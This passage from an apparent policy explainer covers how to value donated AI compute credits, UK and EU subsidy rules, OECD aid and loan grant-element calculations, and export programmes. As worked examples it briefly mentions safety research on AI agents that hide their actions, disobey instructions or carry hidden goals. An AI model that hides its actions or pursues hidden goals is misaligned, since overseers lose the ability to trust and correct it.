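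Besides the model version, the dates and the permissions, a record of such access should therefore include:

- the tokens or chip-hours the evaluator used;
- the hours that the developer's staff spent on support;
- any payment, in either direction;
- the developer's added cost, if it will disclose it.

If the model later goes on sale, the auditor can also report what the tokens would have cost at the launch price, but should leave that figure out of any total.

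Some restricted models have list prices. Anthropic's August list puts Claude Mythos 5.1, which has limited availability, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, the same as the widely available Fable 5.1. An analyst could therefore value credits for a restricted model, such as those in Anthropic's cybersecurity initiative Project Glasswing, at its list price. But that leaves out the value of being allowed to use Mythos at all, which for a security company could far exceed the value of the tokens.

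### What serving a model costs

Outsiders had little evidence of what developers spend to serve their models until Anthropic's listing documents recently provided some. Tom's Hardware reports that in the first half of 2026 the company had $16.29 billion in revenue and spent $2.38 billion on serving paying customers, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue.

At this ratio, access that comparable buyers get for $12,000 would cost about $1,750 to serve, far less than the $5,000 in the example. A supplier that charged a third of the benchmark price, or $4,000, would still make $2,250. A deep discount can therefore subsidise the recipient and still be profitable for the supplier.

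The 15 cents is an average across all of Anthropic's products, and a long test on an expensive model may cost more or less. The average also changes quickly. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent $1.02 billion serving customers on revenue of $1.16 billion, or 88 cents per dollar. At that ratio, the same access would have cost about $10,500. Anyone who values credits at cost should therefore state which period the cost comes from.

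Serving an additional customer can also cost more than serving the average one. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5 billion on computing under short-term commitments, and it says this capacity costs significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. If a large gift of credits makes the company rent more short-term capacity, the short-term price is the right measure of the added cost.

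Counting all computing costs gives a much higher figure. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) puts them at 58% of the company's revenue in that quarter, or about $7,000 for every $12,000 of sales. This total also covers training and research, most of which Anthropic would have paid for whether or not it gave the group any credits, so that spending does not belong in the added cost. Training costs are relevant to what paying customers are charged, since a company could reasonably argue that its prices must recover them.

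Opportunity cost is harder to estimate. Anthropic says customer demand has consistently exceeded its computing capacity. Free use may therefore displace paying customers or the company's own research. Anthropic treats its computing as one shared pool and does not disclose how it divides that pool, so outsiders cannot tell which is displaced. OpenAI charges less for its Flex service because replies are slower and capacity is sometimes unavailable. Similar terms might lower the opportunity cost of free access, since researchers who can work at quiet times probably displace much less.

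Donated credits are hard to find even in detailed accounts. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at most $640 million on free access to Claude in the first half of 2026, which it counts separately from the cost of serving paying customers. The estimate has no separate figure for safety researchers, whose share is probably tiny.

### Do list prices exaggerate generosity?

Valuing research credits at list price can overstate a company's generosity. If serving customers costs the company 15 cents per dollar of list price, a $1,000 credit costs it about $150 in computing. Valuing that credit at $1,000 makes it look equal to a foundation's $1,000 cash grant, which costs the foundation the full amount.

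The company can reply that a $1,000 credit saves the researcher $1,000, regardless of what it costs to provide. This is often true for small awards. A doctoral student who needs $1,000 of tokens has no sales representative and cannot negotiate a discount, so she would have paid the list price.

The reply is weaker for the group in the example. It saved $12,000 only if it would otherwise have bought every token at the list price. If it had only $4,000 to spend, it saved nothing, because it would have spent $4,000 either way. It did get four times as many tokens as $4,000 would have bought at the list price, which may be very valuable for its research. But if someone had offered it $12,000 in cash instead, it might have used half to hire an assistant.

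Even when the researcher does save the full amount, and so has reason to record it in her accounts, her saving does not justify the company adding that figure to its cash donations. The company could fairly say publicly that it supplied $16,000 of access at list prices, charged $4,000 for it and spent $5,000 on serving it. For larger pledges, the public often cannot check how much the company spends on serving the access. OpenAI has filed its listing documents confidentially, so the public cannot use them to estimate what its $1 billion of subsidised Daybreak access will cost it.

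## Keeping public computing support within subsidy law

Subsidy law restricts what public bodies can give to businesses. A university group and a start-up can receive the same free time on a public supercomputer, but the start-up may have to show that it is paying a large part of the project's other costs. The designers of a public computing scheme therefore have to work out which users are acting as businesses and how much each one gains.

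### The British test

Under the *Subsidy Control Act 2022*, public support is a subsidy only if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. A public authority gives it, directly or indirectly, from public resources.
2. It gives an economic advantage to one or more enterprises.
3. It is specific, meaning that it benefits some enterprises over others.
4. It affects, or could affect, competition or investment within the United Kingdom, or trade or investment with other countries.

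The UK government tells recipients that free use of equipment can be a subsidy, so non-cash support such as free hours on a supercomputer can be one too.

An enterprise has an economic advantage if it gets better terms than it could reasonably have expected on the market. This is much like comparing a price with the benchmark. According to Mondaq's *Subsidy control key lessons from a recent Competition Appeal Tribunal decision*, the tribunal that reviews subsidies treats the market comparison as an objective test and puts the burden on the challenger.

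A competitive call easily meets the third condition, because the winners get something that other firms don't. The fourth is also easy to meet, since a possible effect on competition is enough.

A developer that gives away its own credits does not meet the first condition. Credits that a developer donates to a public body are harder to classify, because the public body may control who receives them. Anyone running a scheme that passes such credits to companies should get legal advice before treating the credits as private gifts.

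### University research

Universities often fall outside these rules because they are not acting as enterprises, but their legal form does not exempt them. The law firm CMS explains that universities, charities and public bodies count as enterprises to the extent that they offer goods or services on a market.

The UK government's *Research, Development and Innovation Streamlined Route Guidance* states that funding for basic research is highly unlikely to be a subsidy when the recipient is a university that is not acting commercially. A small share of commercial activity, for example less than 20%, does not change this. Basic research is work done to gain new knowledge without a particular application in view. Much safety research has a particular application, such as a better test for deception, so a university cannot rely on this point alone. But the guidance also states that universities,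 research organisations and charities typically act non-commercially and receive funding that is not a subsidy. Hill Dickinson's *Universities and Subsidy Control* (2024) likewise states that teaching and research rarely count as economic activity, but advises checking commercial collaborations carefully.

Suppose a university group uses free public computing to develop a test for hidden goals in AI models and publishes it. This is unlikely to involve a subsidy. If the group then charges banks for running the same test on the same free machines, it is providing a service on a market. If it charges one bank far less than a commercial tester would, the bank may also be receiving an indirect subsidy.

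Public funding for a company's basic research may not be a subsidy if the company has no commercial application in view, but the authority has to decide case by case.

The national research funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), draws a simpler line, between academic and non-academic organisations. Its *AI open access call* (2026), which offered time on Isambard-AI, did not require academic organisations to state their project costs or pay a minimum share of them. It required businesses and other non-academic organisations to do both for feasibility studies, industrial research and experimental development. A nonprofit that tests AI models and sells nothing might not be an enterprise under the Act, but it would apparently still have had to meet those terms.

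### EU and WTO rules

| Rules | What they cover | How they identify a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| UK *Subsidy Control Act 2022* | Support from a British public authority to enterprises | Terms better than the enterprise could reasonably have expected on the market |
| EU State aid law | Support from a member state, or through its resources, that favours certain businesses, threatens competition and affects trade between member states | An advantage the business would not have had under normal market conditions |
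| WTO Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures | Specific government support that affects trade in goods | Terms better than the market offers; for a service the government supplies, a price below adequate remuneration in local market conditions |

Free computing time for a selected company is likely to be a benefit under all three, but the consequences differ. An EU member state may not give aid that meets the test in Article 107(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union unless the European Commission has approved it or an exemption covers it. In Britain, an authority can give a subsidy once it has judged that the subsidy is consistent with statutory principles and breaks no prohibition, but it must first refer the largest and riskiest subsidies to the Subsidy Advice Unit. The Department for Business and Trade's *UK subsidy control regime* (2025) recorded in August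 2025 that the threshold for extra scrutiny in non-sensitive sectors had risen from £10 million to £25 million.

EU rules still apply to some British subsidies that affect trade in goods between Northern Ireland and the EU. That arrangement doesn't cover services, so a Belfast firm that sells an online safety tool is probably unaffected. A firm there that uses free computing to design robots should check whether the rules apply.

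The World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement allows other countries to act against the harmful effects of subsidised imports, for example with extra duties. It covers goods, so it has little bearing on most safety research. Until the end of 1999, it protected some research subsidies, up to 75% of the cost of industrial research and 50% of the cost of development before a product was ready for the market. The Department for Business and Trade's *Statutory Guidance for the United Kingdom Subsidy Control Regime* (2025) explains that the British Act supports compliance with the WTO agreement, which also applies independently of the Act.

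British law also prohibits subsidies that depend on exports or on the use of domestic goods or services. A ministry that gave firms computing credits on condition that they spent them only on British services could therefore break the law, even if the amount was small.

### The research route and its caps

British authorities can avoid assessing each award against the principles by using a "streamlined route", a ready-made scheme with fixed conditions. The one for research is the *Research, Development and Innovation Streamlined Subsidy Scheme* (2023) from BEIS, then the business ministry. It runs until 4 January 2029 and limits both the amount of a subsidy and its share of the project's eligible costs. Eligible costs, such as staff, equipment and computing, must arise directly from the project and be strictly necessary for it.

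This share differs from the subsidy rate used earlier. A firm that gets free computing has a 100% subsidy rate on that computing, but if the computing is worth £200,000 and the whole project costs £500,000, the subsidy covers 40% of eligible costs.

For industrial research and experimental development, the maximum is £3 million per enterprise per project, or the following share of eligible costs if that is lower:

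| Size of firm | Industrial research | Experimental development |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 70% | 45% |
| Medium | 60% | 35% |
| Large | 50% | 25% |

Industrial research seeks new knowledge for developing or significantly improving products, processes or services. Experimental development uses existing knowledge to build new or improved ones. The shares are lower for experimental development because it is closer to the market, and the government expects firms to find private money more easily there.

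The open access call used these percentages for small and medium firms but did not name the route. Successful applicants received only computing, and each firm had to cover the rest of its eligible costs. The call gave no figure for large firms, but an earlier call from UKRI (2025) set the same 50% and 25%.

Suppose a small firm wants 100,000 chip-hours, worth £200,000 at an assumed market price of £2 an hour for comparable time. An experimental development project would need eligible costs of at least £444,400, with the firm paying £244,400. An industrial research project would need at least £285,700, with the firm paying £85,700. The largest award in the call, 1.4 million chip-hours, would be worth £2.8 million at this price. It would exceed the route's £3 million limit if the price were above about £2.14 an hour.

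A project can combine both kinds of work. Suppose a small firm is building a monitor that detects when AI agents hide their actions, and the project costs £800,000. If half the money goes on researching how agents hide their actions and half on turning the results into a product, the cap is 57.5%, or £460,000. If the firm already knows how to detect the behaviour and only needs to build the product, the cap is £360,000. Applicants therefore have a reason to describe product development as research, so the authority should check the description against the work plan.

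Collaboration raises the cap by 15 percentage points. Both sides must share the planning, risks and results, so paying a university to run some tests doesn't count. A university can be the partner if it has the right to publish its own results.

#### Where mistakes are likely

A firm can get its size category wrong. The UK government clarified in updated guidance in 2025 that the route uses the company-size thresholds in force in January 2023. A small firm must meet at least two of three limits: turnover of £10.2 million, a balance sheet of £5.1 million and 50 employees. A firm with turnover of £12 million, a balance sheet of £6 million and 40 employees is therefore medium-sized under the route but small under the higher thresholds that have applied to company accounts since April 2025. UKRI's call referred applicants to general guidance on company accounts, so a medium-sized firm could easily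 claim 45% when its limit was 35%. Companies under common control also count as one enterprise, so a start-up may have to include its parent's figures.

Subsidies for the same project also count together towards the cap. Suppose a small firm with a £600,000 experimental development project has already received a £100,000 public grant for it and then asks for computing worth £200,000. The combined subsidy would be 50% of costs, above the 45% cap, so the authority could give at most £170,000 more.

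The official documents disagree on whether earlier subsidies count towards the percentage cap. The scheme requires authorities to include them when applying both the cash limit and the percentage cap. The guidance, including the 2025 version, says they count only towards the cash limit. Under the guidance, the full £200,000 of computing would pass, since it is only a third of the project's costs. The scheme sets the legal conditions, so an authority should follow its stricter rule. A subsidy that does not meet those conditions loses the route's protection from challenge in the tribunal.

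Authorities must list awards above £100,000 made under the route in a public database within three months. An auditor can search it for other support to the same firm. But *UK Subsidy Control*, a summary by the law firm TLT of the first official review of the regime, reports complaints about incomplete, duplicate and out-of-date entries. Finding no entries is therefore weak evidence that a firm has received no other support.

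### The July 2026 cloud call

The AI Research Resource also pays for commercial cloud computing. The UK government's *Cloud access call* (2026) offered small and medium firms up to £400,000 each in credits to spend with approved suppliers, and aimed to select about 20 projects. Applications opened on 17 July and closed a week later. The Hartree Centre, a public computing centre, allocates the credits and provides software engineers to projects that need them. The engineers' time is also a benefit, so the valuation should include it.

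The government said it intended to use the streamlined research route, but the call names no category within the route and gives no percentages. It is therefore not possible to confirm that the 45% and 35% caps governed the awards. Several categories could fit, and they would require very different project costs for a full £400,000 award:

| Possible category | Small firm's cap | Costs needed | Medium firm's cap | Costs needed |
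|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility study | 70% | £571,400 | 60% | £666,700 |
| Industrial research | 70% | £571,400 | 60% | £666,700 |
| Experimental development | 45% | £888,900 | 35% | £1,142,900 |
| Innovation services | 50% | £800,000 | 50% | £800,000 |

These totals include the £400,000 of computing. If the experimental development caps applied, a small firm would have to cover £488,900 of other costs and a medium firm £742,900. Staff wages count for time spent on the project, so not all of this would have to be new spending.

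The innovation services category is plausible because its definition mentions cloud services. Its £500,000 cash limit is lower, but still above the maximum award. However, its eligible costs are much narrower, covering patents, some staff on loan from research bodies or large companies, and innovation services, but not the firm's ordinary research wages. A firm whose only costs are the wages of ten engineers might qualify for £400,000 as experimental development but for much less under innovation services.

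An auditor should ask for the category, the eligible costs and the calculated percentage for each award. Under the research route, the authority must obtain evidence of anticipated costs before giving a subsidy, so this information should exist even though the published call doesn't request it.

The subsidy may also be worth less than the face value of the credits, because the guidance values non-grant support by comparing it with commercial terms. The face value is a safer figure when nobody can show that a discount was available to the firm.

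#### Additionality and the ballot

The call scored applications on additionality, meaning the difference the support would make, and on national benefit, impact and whether the firm could deliver the project. Under the streamlined route, an authority generally can't subsidise a project that has already started, because the firm might have done it anyway. There are exceptions for widening or speeding up a project, and for work that would not be viable without an early start that the authority has authorised in writing.

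Neither check proves much, because a firm can delay its official start date even if it already has a fully funded plan. Assessors should therefore also look at its earlier bills and budgets.

The call also had a fallback procedure that weakened the additionality score. If too many firms applied, the government would filter them on national benefit and deliverability and then choose by ballot. Two eligible projects would then have the same chance even if only one of them needed help to go ahead. It is unclear whether the government held a ballot.

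The caps for later calls could change. TLT reported in September 2026 that the government expected to publish a revised research route that autumn. An authority planning an award should check which version is in force when it makes the commitment.

### Sovereign AI grants

How a recipient plans to use the results matters even more in the Sovereign AI Fund's *Sovereign AI Strategic Assets Grants Programme* (2026). The programme offered grants of £1 million to £9 million for building datasets or automated laboratories, from an initial budget of £9 million. It does not fund computing time as such, so it is separate from the Sovereign AI start-up offer on the AI Research Resource.

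A project can receive up to 100% of its eligible costs if its creator will not exploit the results commercially and will give others broad, open access without discrimination. A project that brings its creator commercial benefit ordinarily receives up to 50%. The fund may go up to 70% if the project would not proceed at a lower rate, the request is the minimum necessary, and others will benefit widely through enforceable access. Private sources must cover the rest of a commercial project's costs.

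Suppose a team wants to spend £2 million on a dataset of cases in which AI agents disobeyed instructions. This might fit the fund's focus on AI trust and assurance. If the team plans to give the dataset away, it can ask for the full £2 million. If it plans to sell access, it can ordinarily ask for up to £1 million, or £1.4 million in an exceptional case. Since the smallest grant is £1 million, a commercial project funded at the ordinary rate must cost at least £2 million.

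| Planned use of the work | Support | Largest public share |
|---|---|---|
| University publishes its research | Isambard-AI time, open access call | No percentage cap |
| Small firm seeks new knowledge for a product | Isambard-AI time, open access call | 70% of eligible costs |
| Small firm builds the product | Isambard-AI time, open access call | 45% of eligible costs |
| Any eligible organisation builds an open dataset | Sovereign AI grant | 100% of eligible costs |
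| Any eligible organisation builds a dataset for commercial benefit | Sovereign AI grant | Ordinarily 50%, exceptionally 70% |

Open projects funded at the 100% rate can still fall under subsidy law. A company that gives away a dataset may gain an advantage, for instance by building it around its own software. If the grant is a subsidy, the streamlined research route cannot cover it at 100%, and a £9 million grant is three times the route's cash limit for research projects. The government would need another legal basis, such as its own assessment against the principles.

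The team also promises openness before it has built anything, so the agreement should specify who gets access, for how long and at what price. Otherwise, a team that makes its dataset free for one year and expensive afterwards would have received the wrong rate.

### AI Factories in the EU

The EU's AI Factories are centres that give researchers and companies computing time and technical help. They use supercomputers from the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a partnership between the EU, participating countries and private members. The EU and the countries that host the machines each control part of the computing time.

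The 2021 regulation made the EU's share of computing time free for public-sector users. Industrial users could also get free time for research funded by certain EU programmes, and small and medium firms could get it for their own innovation work where appropriate. Companies had to pay a market-based price for commercial use, and commercial services could take up at most 20% of the EU's time on each machine. The EU amended the regulation in 2024 to add AI Factories, and individual calls set their own conditions, so an applicant should check the current terms before relying on free access.

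A separate 20% limit applies to public funding of research facilities generally. Under the Commission's 2022 framework for research aid, a facility used almost entirely for non-economic work can fall outside State aid rules if its economic work is purely ancillary. The economic work must use the same inputs, such as equipment and staff, as the facility's main work and take up no more than 20% of its annual capacity. For example, a facility with 10 million chip-hours a year could provide up to 2 million for economic work.

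The 20% limit concerns aid to the facility, so a company that receives some of those 2 million hours free may still be getting aid itself. Money that EU institutions manage directly is generally not State aid, because no member state controls it. Two firms on the same supercomputer could therefore face different rules if one uses the EU's share of computing time and the other uses the host country's.

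The EU's block exemption, which lets countries give certain aid without prior approval, sets the same basic percentages for research projects as the British route. It is under revision, and CMS's *EU Competition Law Briefing* predicted that the Commission would adopt a new version, with revised rules on research aid, at the end of 2026 and bring it into force on 1 January 2027.

### Why a safety purpose is not an exemption

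Subsidy rules concern economic effects, so a safety purpose does not by itself exempt an award. A small firm may want free computing to build a tool that stops chatbots from helping with serious crimes. Safety may be the funder's only reason to pay, and therefore the principal purpose. But if the firm will sell the tool, free computing still gives it an advantage over rivals that pay for their own. A university chemist studying proteins on the same machine has no safety purpose, but her award is probably not a subsidy.

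The purpose can still help to justify a subsidy. An authority that makes its own assessment first identifies a policy objective and checks whether a subsidy is the right tool. It then considers incentives and harm to competition before weighing the benefits against the harm. A serious risk that no customer will pay to reduce is a good reason to intervene. Under the streamlined route, recipients must intend to exploit their results in or from the United Kingdom, but exploitation can include social benefits as well as sales. A firm that publishes a safety test free of charge could therefore meet that condition.

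Some useful safety work won't qualify as research and development, which must be novel, creative, uncertain in outcome, systematic and capable of being transferred or reproduced. Running the same established tests before every product update may be responsible, but it is hard to call it novel. Public computing for these tests would need another legal basis, such as the allowance for small amounts of assistance, which has its own limit on the total over three years.

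The authority should also make any award under the route conditional on the recipient using it for its intended purpose, so that it can recover the value of any part used for something else. If a firm receives £200,000 of computing for a safety study and uses a quarter of it to train an unrelated product, the authority should be able to reclaim £50,000.

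## Recording support to other countries as aid, export credit or sale

When a government supports AI access in another country, an official may have to decide how to record that support in aid and trade statistics. The government could help a foreign ministry get $10 million of computing by giving it the money, lending it the money on soft terms, financing a purchase from one of the government's own exporters, or asking its ambassador to recommend a supplier. Only some of these count as aid, and donor countries have argued since the 1960s about where the boundaries lie.

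### The OECD's test for aid

Official development assistance (ODA) is the figure behind almost every target for foreign aid. The Development Assistance Committee (DAC), a group of donor countries at the OECD, first defined it in 1969. Under the current definition in the OECD's *Official development assistance*, a grant or loan must meet four conditions:

1. Source: a public body provides it, which can include a state or local government or an executive agency.
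2. Recipient: it goes to the official sector of a country or territory on the DAC's list, to an international non-governmental organisation, or to a multilateral development institution.
3. Purpose: its main objective is the economic development and welfare of developing countries.
4. Terms: it is concessional. Grants meet this condition automatically, but a loan must be generous enough to reach a fixed threshold.

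Separate rules cover loans to private companies, guarantees and share purchases. Donors can count part of the value of this support as aid if its main purpose is development and it adds something the market would not have provided.

Purpose is often the hardest condition to judge. DebateUS's *OECD explanation* reproduces an older OECD note that describes it as ultimately "a matter of intention". A payment that fails this condition is not counted in the aid total, whereas the purpose markers only describe a project's aims.

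A company's own donation isn't official aid, because no government has paid for it. If a developer gives a public university in Ghana $500,000 in credits, that doesn't count as official aid even if an embassy hosts the ceremony or the gift does more good than much official aid. The OECD says its current measure of aid reflects donor effort, so an aid agency that hands out donated credits should claim at most its own costs, such as the staff time it spent choosing recipients. If the agency bought the credits, it could record what it paid.

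### Which safety access could pass

The table applies the test to six invented cases. The results are judgements, since the DAC has no specific rule for safety access.

| Arrangement | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An aid agency buys API credits for a public university in Ghana to test medical chatbots in local languages | Aid | Public money pays for work that protects local patients |
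| A developer gives the same university the same credits | Not official aid | No government pays |
| An aid agency teaches a developing country's regulator to test AI systems before hospitals buy them | Aid | The regulator can protect the public better |
| A donor's safety institute pays a Brazilian public university to look for hidden goals in frontier models | Probably not aid | Brazil is eligible, but its development is not the main aim |
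| The same institute gives computing time to a university in Japan | Not aid | Japan is not on the DAC's list |
| A donor's interior ministry pays a Kenyan public university to test whether chatbots would help terrorists | Probably not aid | The main aim is security |

The Brazilian case is typical of alignment research. If the donor would have paid for identical work in Japan, Brazil's development was not the reason for the grant. The university's work could still prevent a disaster that would hurt Brazilians, and poor countries may be less able to protect themselves from a dangerous AI system. But if such benefits were enough for research to count as aid, most medical, climate and defence research would count too, because nearly everyone benefits from it eventually.

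Britain could not record a grant from the Alignment Project as aid just because the recipient worked in an eligible country. It would need to identify a problem in developing countries and document that solving it was the main reason for the grant. A project that combines aid with other aims is easier to record if the donor separates the money first. For example, if the Brazilian university also wanted $200,000 to test the chatbots that local clinics use, an aid agency could fund those tests under a separate agreement.

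Security exclusions are a particular problem for work on dangerous abilities. Donors can't report military equipment or services as aid, and the OECD also excludes anti-terrorism activities. *Official Development Assistance* (2021), an OECD brochure, also excludes promoting donors' security interests. A test of whether a model helps people make weapons may therefore not qualify as aid, even when an eligible university runs it. Protecting a developing country's hospital computers from criminals is more likely to qualify, as long as the documents show that the project is for the hospital's patients.

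### When the support is a loan

A grant counts at its full value. The UK government's *Grant Equivalent Technical Note* gives grants a grant element of 100%, because the recipient pays nothing back. For a loan, donors have to estimate how much of the money is in effect a gift.

The grant element is the face value of the loan minus the present value of everything the borrower will pay, as a percentage of the face value. Present value is what a future payment is worth today. At a discount rate of 9%, $109 due in a year is worth $100 now, and $109 due in ten years is worth about $46. According to the OECD's *Glossary of statistical terms and concepts of development finance*, the grant element depends on the interest rate, the discount rate, the length of the loan, and the time before repayment starts.

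Suppose a donor government lends a science ministry $10 million to buy computing for tests of the AI systems its public services use. The ministry pays 2% interest once a year and repays the whole $10 million after ten years. If it is in one of the least developed countries, the calculation at 9% is:

- interest: $200,000 a year for ten years, with a present value of $1.28 million;
- repayment: $10 million / 1.09¹⁰ = $4.22 million;
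- total present value: $5.51 million;
- grant element: ($10 million − $5.51 million) / $10 million = 44.9%.

For a loan of this shape, with annual interest and a single repayment at the end, a shorter formula gives the same answer:

grant element = (1 − r/d) × (1 − 1/(1 + d)ⁿ)

Here r is the interest rate, d the discount rate and n the number of years.

The OECD's discount rates start from a base of 5% and add 1, 2 or 4 percentage points depending on the borrower's income group. Its thresholds also vary by group:

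| Borrower | Discount rate | Threshold | Grant element of this loan | Amount recorded as aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least developed or other low-income country | 9% | 45% | 44.9% | Nothing |
| Lower-middle-income country | 7% | 15% | 35.1% | $3.51 million |
| Upper-middle-income country | 6% | 10% | 29.4% | $2.94 million |

The loan fails the test for the poorest borrowers by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If the donor cut the interest rate from 2% to 1.98%, the grant element would rise to about 45.05% and the donor could record $4.5 million of aid, although the ministry would save only $2,000 a year. An auditor who sees an odd rate such as 1.98% should check whether the donor set it to reach the threshold. Setting a rate for this purpose is legal, and the higher threshold probably does encourage donors to lend to the poorest countries on softer terms.

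Donors can't report a loan as aid, even one above the threshold, if its terms conflict with the International Monetary Fund's policy on debt limits or the World Bank's related borrowing policies. These policies matter most for countries already struggling with debt. Donors must also record the aid in the years they pay out the loan. If the lower-middle-income ministry in the table received half the money this year, the donor would record about $1.76 million now and the rest later.

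These discount rates are controversial because a higher rate makes the same loan look more generous. The Brookings Institution's *A note on current problems with ODA as a statistical measure* (2019) argues that the rules exaggerate donors' effort. It points to total official support for sustainable development (TOSSD), a parallel measure of development finance under which a loan counts as concessional only if its grant element is at least 35% at a 5% discount rate. The computing loan's grant element is only 23.2% at that rate. The same loan could therefore appear as aid to a lower-middle-income country in one set of official figures and as non-concessional finance in another.

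Many readers will find an older test online, which applied to data up to 2017 and used a 25% threshold and a 10% discount rate for every country. The loan would pass that test everywhere, with a grant element of 49.2%, so a calculator built on the old rule gives the wrong answer for the poorest countries. The OECD's *Modernising official development assistance (ODA) frequently asked questions* (2025) acknowledges a continuing debate over whether the changes strengthened or weakened the measure.

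None of these percentages measures the subsidy on the computing itself. If the ministry spends the loan on chips at the market price, the supplier has made an ordinary sale, and any subsidy comes from the lender through the cheap loan.

### Tied aid and export credits

Tied aid is aid that the recipient must spend on goods or services from the donor's country or a small group of countries. It can still be official aid if development is its main purpose. Suppose an American agency gives a Kenyan regulator $1 million that it can spend only on American models. The grant may be useful, but the regulator cannot use it to test a Chinese open-weight model on rented European computers, even if local hospitals are using that model.

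Tying a grant to a supplier matters less when the recipient would have chosen that supplier anyway. A team that wants to study Claude needs access to Claude, so it may spend an untied grant with Anthropic too. The record should show both what the agreement requires and where the money went.

An official export credit is a loan, guarantee or insurance policy that a government provides to help its own exporters sell abroad. A ministry in another country might get a ten-year loan to buy servers when private banks would lend for no more than five. The longer term benefits the ministry, but the lending government offers it to help its exporter win the order and expects repayment. A below-market interest rate alone does not make an export credit aid.

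Aid and export credit can be hard to tell apart, because a government can use a cheap tied loan to win a contract and call it development aid. An OECD agreement on export credits limits this by setting a minimum concessionality level for tied aid, generally 35%, or 50% for the least developed countries. The agreement calculates concessionality with its own discount rates, which follow market interest rates, so a donor tying the computing loan to its own suppliers cannot reuse the percentages in the table above and should consult the version of the agreement in force.

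### The American AI Exports Program

The American AI Exports Program is a useful test of these categories because it involves public support, foreign governments and frontier AI, but its official documents make clear that its purpose is to sell American products. President Trump created it with Executive Order 14320 in July 2025. *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), published in the Federal Register, describes a national effort to support the American AI industry and make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries.

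In the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), the Commerce Department asked groups of companies to offer complete packages, from chips and cloud services to data systems, models, cybersecurity and applications. A package is presumed to meet the American-content part of the national-interest test if at least 51% of the value of its hardware is American. Americans must normally own and control at least 51% of any company that owns the model. For an open-weight model, an American-controlled company can meet this condition by providing the deployment and support instead. Officials choose packages according to the American national interest, and companies do not have to show that a package would help a poor country or reduce risks from AI. Training and capacity-building are optional in a proposal.

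Companies submitted 78 applications by the end of June, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). In November the department selected 33 consortia. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* counts 19 lead companies, because several companies lead more than one consortium. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that American diplomats will offer the packages to foreign buyers from a "menu". Applications for single deals were due to open on 30 November, and these need not cover the whole range of technology.

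The programme is now called the American SI Exports Program. An executive order of 29 September 2026 replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal government usage, so anyone looking for contracts needs to search for both terms. The change doesn't mean that the packages contain a new kind of technology.

A place on the menu brings help with introductions to foreign officials, faster reviews of export licences, and referrals for federal finance. It does not guarantee a loan, a licence or a customer. An auditor should therefore classify the support that each deal actually receives:

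| Support for the deal | How to record it |
|---|---|
| An introduction or faster licence review, and the buyer pays the normal price | Commercial sale with export promotion |
| A government loan, guarantee or insurance policy to help the exporter sell | Official export credit |
| A federal investment in a company in a developing country | Investment, with a separate check against the aid rules for private companies |
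| A free feasibility study for a foreign ministry | Export promotion, unless its own documents show that development is the main purpose |

The loans and guarantees are the easiest to classify. In May 2026 the Export-Import Bank of the United States (EXIM), the country's official export credit agency, launched an initiative to finance AI exports and said it was "potentially" unlocking billions of dollars (EXIM, 2026). The initiative, now called ExportSI, counts more foreign content towards the amount it will finance and accepts a simplified statement from the exporter instead of detailed certificates of where the content came from. EXIM says the initiative still requires a reasonable assurance of repayment. These terms may be generous to the exporter, but none of them concerns safety research.

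The feasibility study is harder to classify. If a federal agency pays experts to help a health ministry decide whether it needs an AI system at all, and the ministry is free to buy from anyone, the study looks like development aid. If the experts are allowed to recommend only packages from the menu, it looks more like marketing.

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn against using the programme to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway, and want the government to treat it as economic statecraft. Their concern is additionality, which matters even when nobody claims the support is aid, because a government that finances a purchase the buyer would have made anyway has used its influence or taken on credit risk for nothing.

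An export package could still include some safety access. If a consortium sells a government a chatbot and gives an independent local university free access to test it, the university's access might have a real safety purpose. The record should list that access separately and the rest of the package as a sale. A foreign agency allowed to buy a restricted model such as Claude Mythos at list price receives something valuable but no subsidy, so permission alone isn't aid.

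### Lessons from vaccines and food aid

Donors have already had to value surplus goods they gave away. During the COVID-19 pandemic, rich countries ordered more vaccine than they needed and later donated some of the extra doses. Campaigners objected to counting these as aid, because governments had bought them to protect their own citizens. Donors replied that the doses were useful to recipients. DAC members could not agree on a common approach, and the OECD suggested a value of $6.72 per excess dose for 2021.

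A single price made the figures easier to compare, but it did not match what each donor had paid. If a government bought a dose for $4 and recorded it at $6.72, it reported $2.72 more aid than it had spent. Even the $4 is questionable if the government would otherwise have thrown the dose away. API credits valued at list price can overstate a donor's spending in the same way. Expiry dates also matter, for credits as well as doses, because a dose close to expiry is worth little to a clinic with no nurses free to give it.

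Access to AI models differs from vaccines in several ways. A government buying doses has a contract that shows the price, but outsiders rarely know what a developer spends on serving a model. The developer can also supply more tokens next week, whereas the surplus doses were a fixed stock. And a developer can close an account in the middle of a study because the user broke a usage policy, but a manufacturer can't withdraw a vaccine on those grounds once a clinic has received it.

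If one country sends free wheat to another as food aid, the recipient may cancel an order from a third country's farmers. Principles agreed at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization in 1954 address this through a "usual marketing requirement", under which the recipient undertakes to keep buying its normal amount of food commercially, usually its average commercial imports over the previous five years. World Trade Organization rules also prohibit donors from tying food aid to commercial sales of farm products to the same country.

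Suppose a university spends $30,000 a year on AI models, half with each of two developers. One developer sells an aid agency $50,000 of credits for the university, which then stops spending its own money on models. The university's use has grown by only $20,000, and the other developer has lost $15,000 in sales. A funder could ask the university to keep spending its existing budget on work the award does not cover.

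Copying the food-aid rule exactly would be a mistake. A five-year average makes sense for wheat but is a poor guide to spending on models whose prices can fall by half in a year, and many safety groups have never had a budget for access. If a small group loses its main grant, requiring it to maintain its old spending would defeat the purpose of helping it. Free wheat also mainly displaces that year's imports, whereas the difficulty of switching models can keep researchers with one supplier for years.

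### The UN's proposals for AI capacity-building

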